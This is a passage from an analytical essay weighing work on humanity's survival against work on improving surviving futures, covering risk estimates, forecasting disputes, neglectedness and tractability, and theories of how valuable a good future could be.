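The crossover is at a risk of q = 1 − F, which is 90% when F is 0.1, 50% when F is 0.5, and 10% when F is 0.9. So if two people agree that the risk is 30%, one who expects mediocre futures will see quality as the larger problem, while one who expects nearly ideal futures will see survival as the larger problem.

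The ratio also equals the odds of survival, S/(1 − S), divided by F/(1 − F). When F is 0.1, F/(1 − F) is one ninth, so the ratio is nine times the odds of survival. It is 36 at odds of 4 to 1 and 891 at odds of 99 to 1. As q approaches zero, the odds and the ratio grow without limit, even though the possible gain from quality can never exceed 0.9.

### The value of a point and the number of points left

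Each additional percentage point of survival probability is worth 0.001 in every row of the table. Someone who lowers their estimate of the risk from 20% to 1% has no reason to value a point any less, but they now think there is one point left to gain instead of twenty.

A point of quality becomes more valuable as the risk falls, because the improvement is more likely to matter, but its value rises only from 0.008 to 0.0099, or about 24%. Between those two rows the ratio increases by a factor of 24.75, which is 20 × 1.2375. The factor of 20 comes from the fall in the number of points of survival left to gain. Only the factor of 1.2375 is a reason to put more resources into a given improvement in F.

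Whether work on survival loses value as risk falls therefore depends on what the work does. A programme that removes a tenth of whatever risk there is adds 0.002 to the product at q = 20% but only 0.0001 at q = 1%. Work on one specific danger can instead become more valuable as overall risk falls. Suppose a pathogen has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of all other dangers. Eliminating it raises S by 0.4 percentage points if the chance of surviving everything else is 80%, but by only 0.05 percentage points if that chance is 10%, because something else would probably have caused a catastrophe anyway. So progress against other risks makes this work more valuable, for the same reason that it makes work on quality more valuable.

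### Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

Published estimates of the risk run from under 1% to about 90%, but they measure different events. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) gives three figures to support the view that survival this century is much more likely than not. Two are for human extinction: about 4% from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and 1% from a survey of superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. The third is Toby Ord's 16% for existential catastrophe of any kind.

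Several more estimates come from *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate among researchers and funders in March 2025. The philosopher Fin Moorhouse asked participants how likely they thought it was that all intelligent life originating on Earth would go extinct this century. His own estimate was well under 1%, while Greg Colbourn, a donor who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, estimated about 90% unless one is enforced.

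| Estimate | Event this century | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 16% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 1% |
| Metaculus, quoted in August 2025 | Human extinction | about 4% |
| Moorhouse, March 2025 | Extinction of all Earth-originating intelligent life, including AI | well under 1% |
| MacAskill, March 2025 | Passing the point of no return for that extinction | 1–5% |
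| Colbourn, March 2025 | Misaligned superintelligent AI destroys the biosphere, absent a moratorium | about 90% |
| MacAskill, August 2025 | Lock-in of a future of near-zero value | below 20% |

Only the first and last rows cover roughly the event that defines S. The others cover human extinction, which *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) also distinguishes from existential risk. A figure for extinction may underestimate q, because it leaves out catastrophes that some humans survive, or overestimate it, because another species might rebuild civilisation.

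Moorhouse's figure is so low because an AI that outlived humanity would count as surviving intelligent life, and he found it hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. Colbourn thought such an AI would probably not count as life and would not matter morally. So part of the gap between them comes from definitions, but Colbourn also expects that, by default, AI developers will build something that kills everyone.

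MacAskill's 1–5% estimate includes the case where a disaster kills humans and most other mammals, and no species capable of technology then evolves before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thought it reasonably plausible that a technological culture like humanity's would be unlikely to evolve again. If so, an engineered pandemic would perhaps be the main route to this kind of extinction.

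The 2020 and 2022 figures are also old, given how quickly AI has changed. One superforecaster commenting on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* said they had moved towards the pessimists' view of AI risk but were still far from believing that doom is more likely than not.

People also disagree about whose estimates to trust. Seth Herd, who works full-time on AI alignment, argued in the comments on MacAskill's post that people become more pessimistic the longer they study the subject, and that superforecasters have spent too little time on it. Another commenter, Arepo, replied that this could be a selection effect, since people who reject the arguments for doom have less incentive to promote their views. Arepo added that superforecasters seem to beat specialists in most fields, but the forecaster Eli Lifland said nobody had established this.

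Will Aldred, who has worked full-time in forecasting, also distrusted superforecasters' long-range predictions, and quoted the forecaster Nuño Sempere to explain one reason. Suppose a worldwide disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. Forecasters who say 2% are right, but until a disaster happens they will have a worse record than those who say nearly 0%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 82%, so the forecasters who were wrong would usually have the better record after a decade.

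Surveys of AI researchers have a different weakness. MacAskill cites one, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, to support the view that survival is likely. Lifland gives such surveys little weight because most AI experts do not consider it their job to forecast what very powerful AI will do. He also gives little weight to Metaculus, where anyone can make a quick forecast, and prefers individuals with good judgement who have studied AI risk at length. This preference is reasonable, but it leaves a small group that the selection effect could easily have shaped.

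Nobody can check a forecast about a whole century in time to learn from it, so the disagreement is likely to last. Someone who can't resolve it should again average before taking the ratio, which means averaging the probabilities when F is fixed. Even a small weight on a pessimistic estimate then lowers the ratio a lot. Giving Colbourn's 90% a weight of one tenth makes q at least 9%, even if the rest of the weight goes to no risk, and the ratio is then at most 91 to 1. The ratio can reach 891 to 1 only if Colbourn's estimate has a weight of about 1% or less.

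### Whether survival is near its ceiling

MacAskill's post suggests that humanity may be closer to the "ceiling" on survival than to the ceiling on quality. Herd read this as a claim that survival is nearly assured, and objected that nobody who looks at AI alignment in detail can put the chance of disaster below 10%. Another commenter, Ben West, pointed out that the claim is only comparative and that MacAskill's own example has a 20% risk. Herd largely accepted the argument after this clarification. If 10% is the lowest defensible figure and F is 0.1, the ratio cannot exceed 81 to 1, and quality is still much the larger problem.

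MacAskill concedes in the post that the argument fails for people who think doom very likely. If F is 10% or less, quality has the greater scale as long as the risk is below 90%, but the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. With F at 10% and a risk of 80%, the ratio is 2.25 to 1 in favor of quality, and quite a small difference in how hard the two problems are would reverse the priority.

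The condition also depends on the low estimate of F. Someone who believes that solving alignment would lead almost automatically to a near-ideal future might set F at 0.9. For that person, a 20% risk of catastrophe makes survival the larger problem, by 2.25 to 1.

Herd also inferred that it could be worth substantially increasing the risk of extinction for a larger gain in quality. The safer the world already is, the larger the increase in risk that a given improvement in quality can justify. Raising F by a tenth, from 0.1 to 0.11, compensates for losing one eleventh of S, which is 7.3 percentage points when S is 0.8 but only 1.8 points when S is 0.2. Anyone who also gives weight to the interests of people alive today, which the product leaves out, would accept a much smaller increase in risk.

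Other commenters objected that surviving one century is the wrong target, because only a lasting reduction in risk secures the long-term future. MacAskill replied that later risk cancels out of the comparison, as L does in the derivation.

### What the next unit of effort achieves

The table shows the total at stake, but a funder needs to know what a little more work would achieve. If each doubling of effort on survival halves the risk q, the next doubling removes q/2 and is worth F × q/2. When F is 0.1, the next doubling is worth 0.01 at a risk of 20%, 0.0025 at 5%, and 0.0005 at 1%.

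Each halving of the risk also takes twice as much effort as the one before. If one unit of effort has cut the risk to 20%, a second unit cuts it to 10% and is worth 0.01. Going from 10% to 5% takes two more units, worth 0.0025 each, and going from 5% to 2.5% takes another four, worth 0.000625 each. Each halving therefore divides the return per unit of effort by four.

This steep decline applies only if the effort is what lowered the risk. Suppose two people agree on how much work has gone into survival, but one thinks the risk is 20% and the other thinks it is 1%. The next doubling takes the same amount of work on either view, so the optimist values it at a twentieth of what the pessimist does. If extra work had instead brought the risk down from 20% to 1%, the next doubling would also take 20 times as much work, and the return per unit of work would be 400 times lower. So q can be low because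 a great deal of work has gone into the problem or because the problem was never very large, and the case for moving to other work is much stronger in the first case.

When q is low, work on quality doesn't have to achieve as much to compete with work on survival. Suppose that doubling the effort on either would take the same resources. At a risk of 20%, doubling the effort on quality would have to raise F by 0.0125, about 1.4% of its shortfall, to do as much good as doubling the effort on survival. At a risk of 1%, it would have to raise F by only about 0.0005, or 0.06% of its shortfall.

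### Neglectedness and tractability

In practice, the budgets are far from equal. MacAskill and Trammell guess that quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival but 10 to 100 times less tractable, and conclude that these factors roughly cancel. They call tractability the least certain part of the comparison.

At the extremes of the two ranges, neglectedness and tractability together could favour either survival or quality by 10 to 1. At a risk of 20%, the ratio of 36 then becomes anything from 3.6 to 360, and at a risk of 50%, the ratio of 9 becomes anything from 0.9 to 90. With F at 0.1, survival could come out ahead only if the risk were above about 47%. Taken literally, then, the guesses favour quality more strongly than MacAskill and Trammell do, who conclude that it is at least in the same ballpark of priority as survival. Their caution is sensible, since the ranges are guesses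 and the true figures may lie outside them.

MacAskill and Trammell argue that tractability usually varies less than scale or neglectedness. They assume logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of resources solves the same share of the original problem. A problem ten times less tractable than their baseline would need about 1,000 times the resources for 10% progress. That is ten doublings (1,024 times the resources) that each solve 1% of the problem, which implies that one doubling solves 10% at the baseline. A problem a hundred times less tractable than the baseline would need a hundred doublings for the same progress, which is more than any budget could supply.

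If survival work is at the baseline and quality work is 100 times less tractable, people can solve only a tiny part of the quality problem, but that part could still be worth solving because the first few doublings cost little. Suppose that the risk is 20% and that quality receives a hundredth of survival's budget. Doubling the quality budget adds 0.1% of 0.72, or 0.00072. Doubling the survival budget adds 10% of 0.02, or 0.002, but costs 100 times as much. The first doubling of the quality budget therefore adds 36 times as much value per dollar. This advantage shrinks as quality work receives more funding. Raising the quality budget to the level of the survival budget takes about 6.6 doublings and adds 0.0048 in total, which is only 2.4 times the gain from spending about the same amount on survival.

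Improving the value of the future given survival may be hard for several reasons. A single company, foundation or country can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or fund alignment research, but good rules for the rights of AI systems or the use of space generally require regulation, often international. People may also oppose some reforms out of self-interest. MacAskill and Trammell added in August 2025 that work in a new field may pay off too late, and that such work looks comparatively better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away. Much of those three years has already passed.

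Their main reason for optimism is that work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens also looked hopeless a decade earlier. There was almost nowhere to work or donate until research clarified the problems and new organisations could absorb money and talent. This precedent shows that such a change is possible, but it is weaker evidence of how often it happens, because the two fields that grew are easier to remember than the many that failed.

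The case for neglectedness also has limits. In Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Tyler John described trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with certain values. He called this view cynical and oversimplified but roughly held it. On this view, powerful people already compete for power, so the neglected opportunities are those that would shift power only in the far future, which few people today are competing over. Longtermists also now focus much more often on dangers such as extreme concentration of power, according to the forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* Some of this may count as work on quality, which would make quality less neglected than it was.

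### How much people would pay to survive

MacAskill and Trammell expect survival to become even less neglected, because most people already want to survive and will spend more as they realise how great the risks are. They illustrate the size of this latent demand with the value of a statistical life, which US government agencies use to measure what citizens would pay to reduce their risk of death. It is about $10 million per death prevented. In a population of about 340 million, a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country would prevent about 340,000 deaths on average. At $10 million each, that is worth about $3.4 trillion, consistent with their figure of over $1 trillion. They don't expect anyone to spend this much, but think warning signs would lead people to spend part of it.

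Two participants in the symposium doubted the calculation. Christopher Clay thought the official figure reflects a government's wish to avoid blame more than public sentiment, and noted that much more is spent per life saved in air transport than in disease prevention. Tremlett described the figure as a yardstick for choosing between ordinary investments. The US government would spend far more to rescue a few hostages, and probably far less on some cheap ways to save lives, so a number designed for small trade-offs need not apply to extinction. These objections are good reasons to distrust the trillion-dollar figure, but they weaken the comparison with quality less, since almost nobody would pay anything to ensure that people use distant galaxies well.

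The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether wanting to survive leads people to act. He argued that people often fail to pursue their own interests when doing so takes foresight, and that they spend more on local sports teams than on research into ageing, which kills nearly everyone. MacAskill answered that people care much more about dying in the next ten years than about dying of old age, and almost never do something they know has a 5% chance of killing them. He argued that the risk would be high only if many laboratory staff, politicians and advisers failed catastrophically at pursuing their own interests.

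David Mathers replied that this doesn't follow. A laboratory that refrains from building dangerous AI seldom stops others from building it, and a single leading laboratory that is too optimistic about safety could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Mathers has the stronger argument, because each person can act reasonably while the group takes a risk that nobody wants. Latent demand for survival is therefore poor evidence that q is low. That demand may still attract money to the problem later, which would reduce the return on further work even if the money failed to reduce the risk.

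### When policymakers already spend against each risk

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, model what a longtermist with a small budget should do if policymakers already divide their money sensibly among the risks they care about. The model works as follows:

- Spending m_i on preventing event i gives it a probability of C_i(m_i). More spending lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less.
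- If the event happens, the number of people now alive falls from 1 to U_i, and the total number of current and future lives falls from 1 to W_i.
- Policymakers care only about people now alive. They move money between risks until an extra dollar does equally well everywhere, so that −C_i′(m_i) × (1 − U_i) equals the same number, λ, for every risk. Here −C_i′(m_i) is the reduction in probability that an extra dollar buys.
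- The longtermist cares about all lives, so an extra dollar is worth −C_i′(m_i) × (1 − W_i).

Replacing −C_i′(m_i) with λ/(1 − U_i) gives the longtermist's return:

λ × (1 − W_i)/(1 − U_i)

Alexandrie and Eden call this fraction the long-term value ratio. It is the share of all current and future lives lost, divided by the share of current lives lost. Human extinction has a ratio of 1 because both shares are 100%. The ratio does not include the event's probability. Extinction risks of 20% and 1% offer the longtermist the same return because policymakers have already spent on each until another dollar was no better spent there than elsewhere.

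Extinction therefore deserves priority in this model only if smaller disasters have a ratio below 1, which requires the population to recover from them. Recovery depends on how people decide how many children to have. In a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, survivors are richer and have more children until numbers return to their old level. If social norms determine family size, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves the population 50% lower indefinitely, and the ratio is 1.

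The Barro–Becker model, a standard economic account of fertility, can even give a ratio above 1. When there are fewer workers, wages rise, so people lose more income by taking time off to raise children. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, shocks that kill more than about 13% of people lead to a larger proportional loss in the long run, and the ratio is highest for shocks that kill about 35%. They caution that this shows only that such cases could exist.

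Their more robust example is a nuclear war that kills half the population and destroys half the capital stock. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages and fertility stay the same and the population never catches up to where it would have been without the war. Preventing this war would mostly raise F, the value given survival, because the world after it would still have far more than near-zero value.

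Alexandrie and Eden also estimate the cost of permanently enlarging the population. Saving a life with malaria nets costs about $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If the increase in population lasts indefinitely and the future would otherwise contain 10²⁴ lives, $100 adds about 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives. That is around 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's earlier estimate for biosecurity spending. But the calculation assumes that the Barro–Becker model holds indefinitely, through any change in technology or reproduction, and Alexandrie and Eden offer it only as an illustration.

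The same ratio can measure how much society neglects the quality of the future. If a change would take away 1% of what people alive today care about and permanently reduce the value of the future by 50%, its ratio is 50, so preventing it would do 50 times as much good per dollar as preventing extinction. If the change would take nothing from people alive today, policymakers would spend nothing to prevent it and the formula would no longer apply. The model therefore can't give a figure for the most neglected problems, such as how distant galaxies are used.

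Its central assumption is also doubtful. Spending on pandemics reduces both mild and extreme ones, so policymakers do not choose a separate budget for each degree of severity. They may also spend too little on extreme ones even by their own standards. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies preventing catastrophes even without longtermism. If governments spend less than that analysis justifies on preventing extinction in particular, the next dollar spent on it does more good than a ratio of 1 implies, and how much more depends on how much risk remains.

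## How close a surviving future would come to the best one

Improving surviving futures could add more value than preventing catastrophe only if F is lower than S. MacAskill puts F below 10%, based on arguments about what is valuable and how people with enormous resources would behave. Two people who agree on every prediction about the future can therefore still disagree about F if they hold different theories of value or compare the future with different best cases.

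### Raising the ceiling

Suppose surviving futures are worth 100 units on average and the best feasible future is worth 1,000, so F is 0.1. An evaluator then learns of a much better way to use distant galaxies, one that people will almost certainly never adopt, and raises the estimated value of the best feasible future to 10,000. Surviving futures are still worth about 100 on average, but F has fallen to 0.01.

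As with the earlier doubling of the ceiling, only the ratio of scale changes, and comparisons between actual projects stay the same. If S is 0.8, then under either ceiling, a project that adds one percentage point to the probability of survival gains 1 unit, and a project that makes surviving futures 2% better gains 1.6 units, so the second project is still better.

Raising the ceiling can also reclassify a surviving future as a catastrophe. MacAskill and Trammell treat a future as near-worthless if its value is within 0.001 of zero, which means within 1 unit under the first ceiling and within 10 units under the second. The same future, worth 5 units, would therefore count as survival under the first ceiling and as a catastrophe under the second.

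### What "a tenth as good" means

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses gambles to define how much value a future has. For example, a future is worth a tenth of the best feasible future if getting it for certain would be exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. The definition works for any moral view that can rank all such gambles consistently. A view that treats some futures as incomparable may not give F a value.

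On this definition, a low F is a startling claim, because F is the expected value over all the ways that a surviving future might go. If F is 0.1, then leaving later risks aside, guaranteeing survival and letting history take its course would be no better than a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that this comparison is about which outcome to hope for. Someone could think the gamble has the better expected outcome and still think it very wrong to impose such a risk on other people.

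In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi use a future they call common-sense utopia as a test case. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, science keeps advancing safely, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. MacAskill and Assadi report a strong intuition that no other future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, would be better than common-sense utopia for certain. If that is right, common-sense utopia is worth at least a thousandth as much as the best future.

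If value is proportional to the number of happy people, a utopia that stays in the solar system is worth only a tiny fraction of the best future. It uses one of roughly 10²² reachable star systems, so a chance of about one in 10²² of filling them all with ideal societies would be just as good. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill called this the most problematic issue facing classical utilitarianism.

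Tyler John asked whether the trouble was only with tiny probabilities. MacAskill said it was not, and gave the example of a less extreme gamble, with a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. If value is proportional to size, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 utopias, twice as much as a guaranteed utopia of the original size. MacAskill admitted that choosing the gamble "seems problematic", but said that theories on which each increase in size adds less value are also really problematic. He did not endorse any of them.

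This is an important admission from someone who puts F below 10%, but it does not imply that F is high. Rejecting the gamble requires only that a utopia 20 times the size be less than 10 times as good. Suppose value grows just slowly enough to make the gamble an even trade, increasing tenfold with every twentyfold increase in size, at every scale. Going from one star system to 10²² would then multiply value by about 10¹⁷, and common-sense utopia would still be worth almost nothing by comparison. Someone who thinks common-sense utopia has a large share of the best value must believe that value almost stops growing at a size not far above it.

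The intuition may also come partly from concern for people alive today. Lukas Gloor, another participant, liked common-sense utopia because it lets existing people and their loved ones carry on, whereas the gamble would probably kill them. That is a good reason to refuse the gamble, but F leaves it out.

### How a good future could lose most of its value

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a future in which nearly everyone is satisfied could still contain a moral catastrophe that its inhabitants do not notice. Most people since the invention of agriculture lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishment. These practices came more from prevailing moral beliefs than from scarcity, and often even the victims did not see them as wrong. People with many different outlooks also condemn the present, for conflicting reasons. A cosmopolitan objects to restrictive borders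 and children dying of preventable diseases, a religious conservative to lost faith and falling marriage rates, and an environmentalist to the destruction of ecosystems.

Future societies will face choices in which no option is safe on every reasonable view. If people own digital minds as they now own software, those minds might live much worse lives than they could have. If digital minds get the vote, they might soon outnumber humans and take control of society, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. A civilisation could also fill space with machines that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or growth. It would miss nearly everything of value if those things matter in themselves, but if only experience matters, a civilisation of rich and varied human lives might waste resources that could have produced more bliss.

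Some mistakes would look like sensible planning. In a version of one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a society discounts the future by 2% a year from 2100. It considers a policy that would make 2100 better by one unit but each of the million years from 2300 worse by half a unit. The discounted loss is only about 0.44 units, so the society adopts the policy, even though the actual loss is about half a million units.

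Someone with tolerant values could reply that these cases show how much moral theories disagree, and that their own theory need not be demanding. Moorhouse and MacAskill call one such position "easygoing liberalism". It holds that a future in which people are rich and free to live as they like already has most of the value of the best one. On that view, few of these mistakes would remove much of the future's value. The disagreement is about whether a single flaw can destroy most of the value of an otherwise good future.

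### Value as a product of several dimensions

A single flaw can cost a future most of its value if that value is the product of several dimensions, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds. If a future scored 60% on each of five dimensions, averaging the scores would put its value at 60% of the maximum, but multiplying them would put it at 0.6⁵, or about 8%. One very low score can reduce the product even further when the other scores are high. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of only 0.02.

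In their toy model, a future's value is the product of five independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The product averages about 0.03, and three quarters of futures score below 0.034. The best feasible future, taken as the 99.99th centile, scores about 0.64. F is the average divided by that score, or about 5%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill support the model with analogies. Personal wealth is distributed roughly as if it were the product of many factors, with a few people far richer than everyone else. A person whose life is excellent apart from severe chronic pain may be closer in wellbeing to the average person than to someone with the same life but no such pain. These analogies make it plausible that good things interact, but they don't provide a value for F, which depends heavily on details that nobody has measured.

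One such detail is the number of dimensions. F would be about 25% with two dimensions and about 1% with ten. Another is whether the scores are independent, since a civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also do well on other questions. If one score between 0 and 1 determined all five dimensions, F would be about 17%, more than three times as high as in the independent model. The model also can't represent futures that are worse than extinction, because no score falls below zero.

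### Value in proportion to resources

F could also be low because a civilisation uses only a small share of the resources it could reach. On a linear theory, the most value that a civilisation can create is proportional to the resources it controls. Its share of the best feasible value is then the share of reachable resources it uses multiplied by how efficiently it uses them. A civilisation that used half of all reachable resources at a tenth of the best efficiency would achieve 5% of the best feasible value. The reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion.

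Total utilitarianism is the standard linear theory, but MacAskill argued in Tremlett's symposium that average utilitarianism is approximately linear too. If even one possible being could turn unlimited resources into wellbeing at a constant rate, the way to raise the average would be to give that being everything.

Andreas Mogensen doubted that the real issue is whether value is linear in resources. If value levels off at a high enough point, some possible futures could still be many orders of magnitude better than the likely ones. MacAskill agreed in principle, but thought that people who believe in a limit do so because of common-sense intuitions, which put it so low that a utopia within the solar system would already be more than halfway there. Mogensen replied that the axioms of expected utility theory also give a reason to believe in a limit, since they require one when extended in the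 most natural way to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. The axioms do not fix where the limit is, so someone who accepts a limit for this reason can still think F is extremely low.

### Whether civilisations converge on the best

Moorhouse and MacAskill call the best futures a narrow target on the assumption that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. The definition of F does not include that assumption. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against inferring from a narrow target that great futures are unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers try to build them.

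This possibility underlies one defence of Dichotomy, the claim that likely futures fall into two clusters, one near zero and one at a very high value. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the optimal path over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve 90%. They compare it to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. If this is right, F is close to 1 and working on quality would gain little.

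One economic argument for expecting a surviving future to come close to the best one is that people's selfish wants may run out while their moral aims do not. Suppose someone gets 100 × ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x on themselves and y units from spending y on doing good. They will spend the first 100 units of money on themselves and the rest on doing good. With 200 units they give away half, and with a million they give away 99.99%. If future people are rich enough, even a weak preference for doing good would lead them to spend almost everything on it.

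MacAskill and Assadi reply that unlimited wants need not be moral ones. Some people want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. A person who wants to be the richest alive is satisfied once they are, but if many people want this, their combined demand for resources has no limit. Moral aims may also be mistaken, and a civilisation could use its galaxies to build temples to the wrong god.

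They also ask what would force an immortal dictator to converge on the good. The dictator might learn what is good and not care. If moral knowledge always changed people's motives, a dictator who liked their present aims could avoid acquiring it. These cases are a strong objection to the idea that every surviving civilisation converges, but a weaker one to the idea that most do, which is enough to make F fairly high. For example, if 60% of surviving civilisations reached 90% of the best value and the rest achieved nothing, F would be 0.54. The estimate of under 10% depends as much on MacAskill's judgement that future people are unlikely to reach the target as on the target being narrow.

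### A low limit on value

A second defence of Dichotomy is that a future close to the best one is easy to achieve. If extra resources add less and less value, and total value can't exceed a fairly low limit, then common-sense utopia and many other good futures are all close to that limit. Humanity would then either die out or achieve most of the possible value. The limit has to be low enough that ordinary good futures come close to it, but high enough that the present world doesn't, because otherwise survival would add little.

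Moorhouse and MacAskill think that most theories with an upper limit on value still make the best futures hard to reach. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity can change the total only slightly, because the universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe and may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough stretch, so the theory is linear in practice, and a utopia confined to the solar system is again worth almost nothing compared with the best future.

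The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. Theories with this kind of limit can violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of total value and a better chance of reaching some. Their results also depend heavily on how they combine good and bad things.

For illustration, let one unit of good be a solar-system utopia, and let x units be worth x/(x + 1), so that value approaches a limit of 1 and one utopia is worth half of that. Some theories subtract bads from goods before applying the formula. Ten units of good and one of bad then count as nine units, worth 0.9. Other theories apply the formula to goods and bads separately and then subtract, which gives 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41. Five units of good with no bad are worth about 0.83 under both kinds of theory, so that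 future is worse than the mixed one under the first kind and better under the second.

The difference is much greater at the scale of the universe. A civilisation might fill 10²² star systems with flourishing and one with misery. If the theory counts goods and bads separately, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bads subtract 0.5, so even this future is worth slightly less than half as much as the best one. Only a civilisation with almost no suffering would come close to the limit, which is also a narrow target.

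If the theory subtracts bad from good first, the single bad system hardly matters, and many futures are near the limit. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point to another odd result, in which a small addition makes a large difference. A million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by a million galaxies of happiness, would be as good as extinction, and adding one solar-system utopia would raise the value of this future from 0 to 0.5.

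They conclude that only a narrow range of theories makes the best futures easy to reach, and that these theories are not very plausible. The second point matters more, because counting the branches of a classification doesn't show how likely each branch is. A theory that first subtracts misery from happiness gives strange results when the two almost balance, and a linear theory gives strange results when it compares common-sense utopia with a gamble. Someone who is surer that the linear theory is wrong about the gamble than that the subtracting theory is wrong about the balanced galaxies could reasonably favour the subtracting theory, which is more tolerant, and set F high.

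### Whether the best uses of resources far exceed all others

The third defence of Dichotomy is compatible with linear value and does not need civilisations to converge. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If the best uses of resources are, on average, more than a thousand times as valuable as the other beneficial uses that people are likely to choose, then a civilisation that produces something other than valorium achieves almost nothing compared with one that produces valorium.

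This claim does not follow from the fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, because many of the likely ones may still be valuable. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors reliably makes cars. The claim depends on how valorium compares with the things that future people will probably make.

The evidence on how much better the best experiences are than ordinary good ones is thin and mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky described moments before epileptic seizures as worth perhaps a whole life. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may do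 the same. MacAskill and Assadi note that these findings could be compatible if experiences differ only a little within a kind but greatly between some kinds. For example, holding newborn twins might be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either might be vastly better than eating ice cream.

MacAskill and Assadi also suggest a personal test, a choice between two ways to spend ten years. In the first, every moment is as good as the best experiences of a person's life. In the second, the person has three days of the best experience that is physically possible, and the rest is neutral. If the best possible experience were well over a thousand times better than the best of an ordinary life, the second option would be the right choice, but most people would probably hesitate or choose the first option. Human preferences may be a poor guide here, because people did not evolve to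 feel as much joy as possible. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

The case for a low F needs a much smaller gap. If valorium is ten times as good as what people typically produce, a civilisation that uses every resource in typical ways achieves about 10% of the best value. A gap of a thousand would create a different problem for the comparison between survival and quality, because typical futures would fall into the near-zero band. Suppose 80% of futures avoid extinction and AI takeover, a tenth of these produce valorium, and the rest become locked into typical uses this century. S would then be 8% and F nearly 100%. Maximising S would be the right policy, but it would include persuading future people to aim at the best uses of resources, which most people would call work on quality.

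### Futures that divide their resources

All three defences tend to treat a future as uniform, but different groups might control different parts of space, and only some might aim at what is best. If value is linear in resources and valorium is far better than everything else, a future in which valorium producers control 30% of resources is worth about 30% of the best. Any share from 0 to 100% is possible, so futures can fall anywhere between the two clusters that Dichotomy describes. Convergence within some groups doesn't change this if other groups never converge.

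People could also change the shares. If better moral views had slightly more support when space settlement began, the valorium producers might control 31% instead of 30%, which would raise F by a percentage point without changing the risk of catastrophe. Individuals can likewise divide their own resources among selfish aims, correct moral aims and mistaken moral aims.

MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that this reply is less clear if value has a low limit. A group with 30% of the reachable universe has far more than it needs to approach such a limit, so the future would be close to the best unless other groups produced a lot of suffering. The reply also requires the division to last, because if one government or AI system eventually took control of everything, the future would again depend on a single set of aims.

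### Uncertainty about the right theory

Nobody can be confident about any of these questions, and MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Averaging a two-cluster distribution with a spread-out one puts some probability between the clusters. Suppose someone is 90% confident in Dichotomy, and a reform would improve surviving futures by 5% if Dichotomy is false and do nothing if it is true. If the stakes are the same either way, the reform improves surviving futures by 0.5% on average. When S is 0.8, that is as good as raising the chance of survival by 0.4 percentage points.

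This result depends on the stakes being equal. If the best futures are far better on theories that support Dichotomy, those theories could dominate the average. The same problem affects any estimate of F by someone who is unsure which theory of value is true. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three equally likely theories. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on a linear theory and 0.8 on each of two theories with a low limit. If the gap in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three, common-sense utopia is worth about 53% of the best overall. The table extends their example to cases where the linear theory has higher stakes than each of the others.

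| Stakes on the linear theory, relative to each limited theory | Share of the best value that common-sense utopia achieves |
|---|---|
| Equal | 53% |
| 10 times | 13% |
| 100 times | 1.6% |
| 1,000 times | 0.2% |

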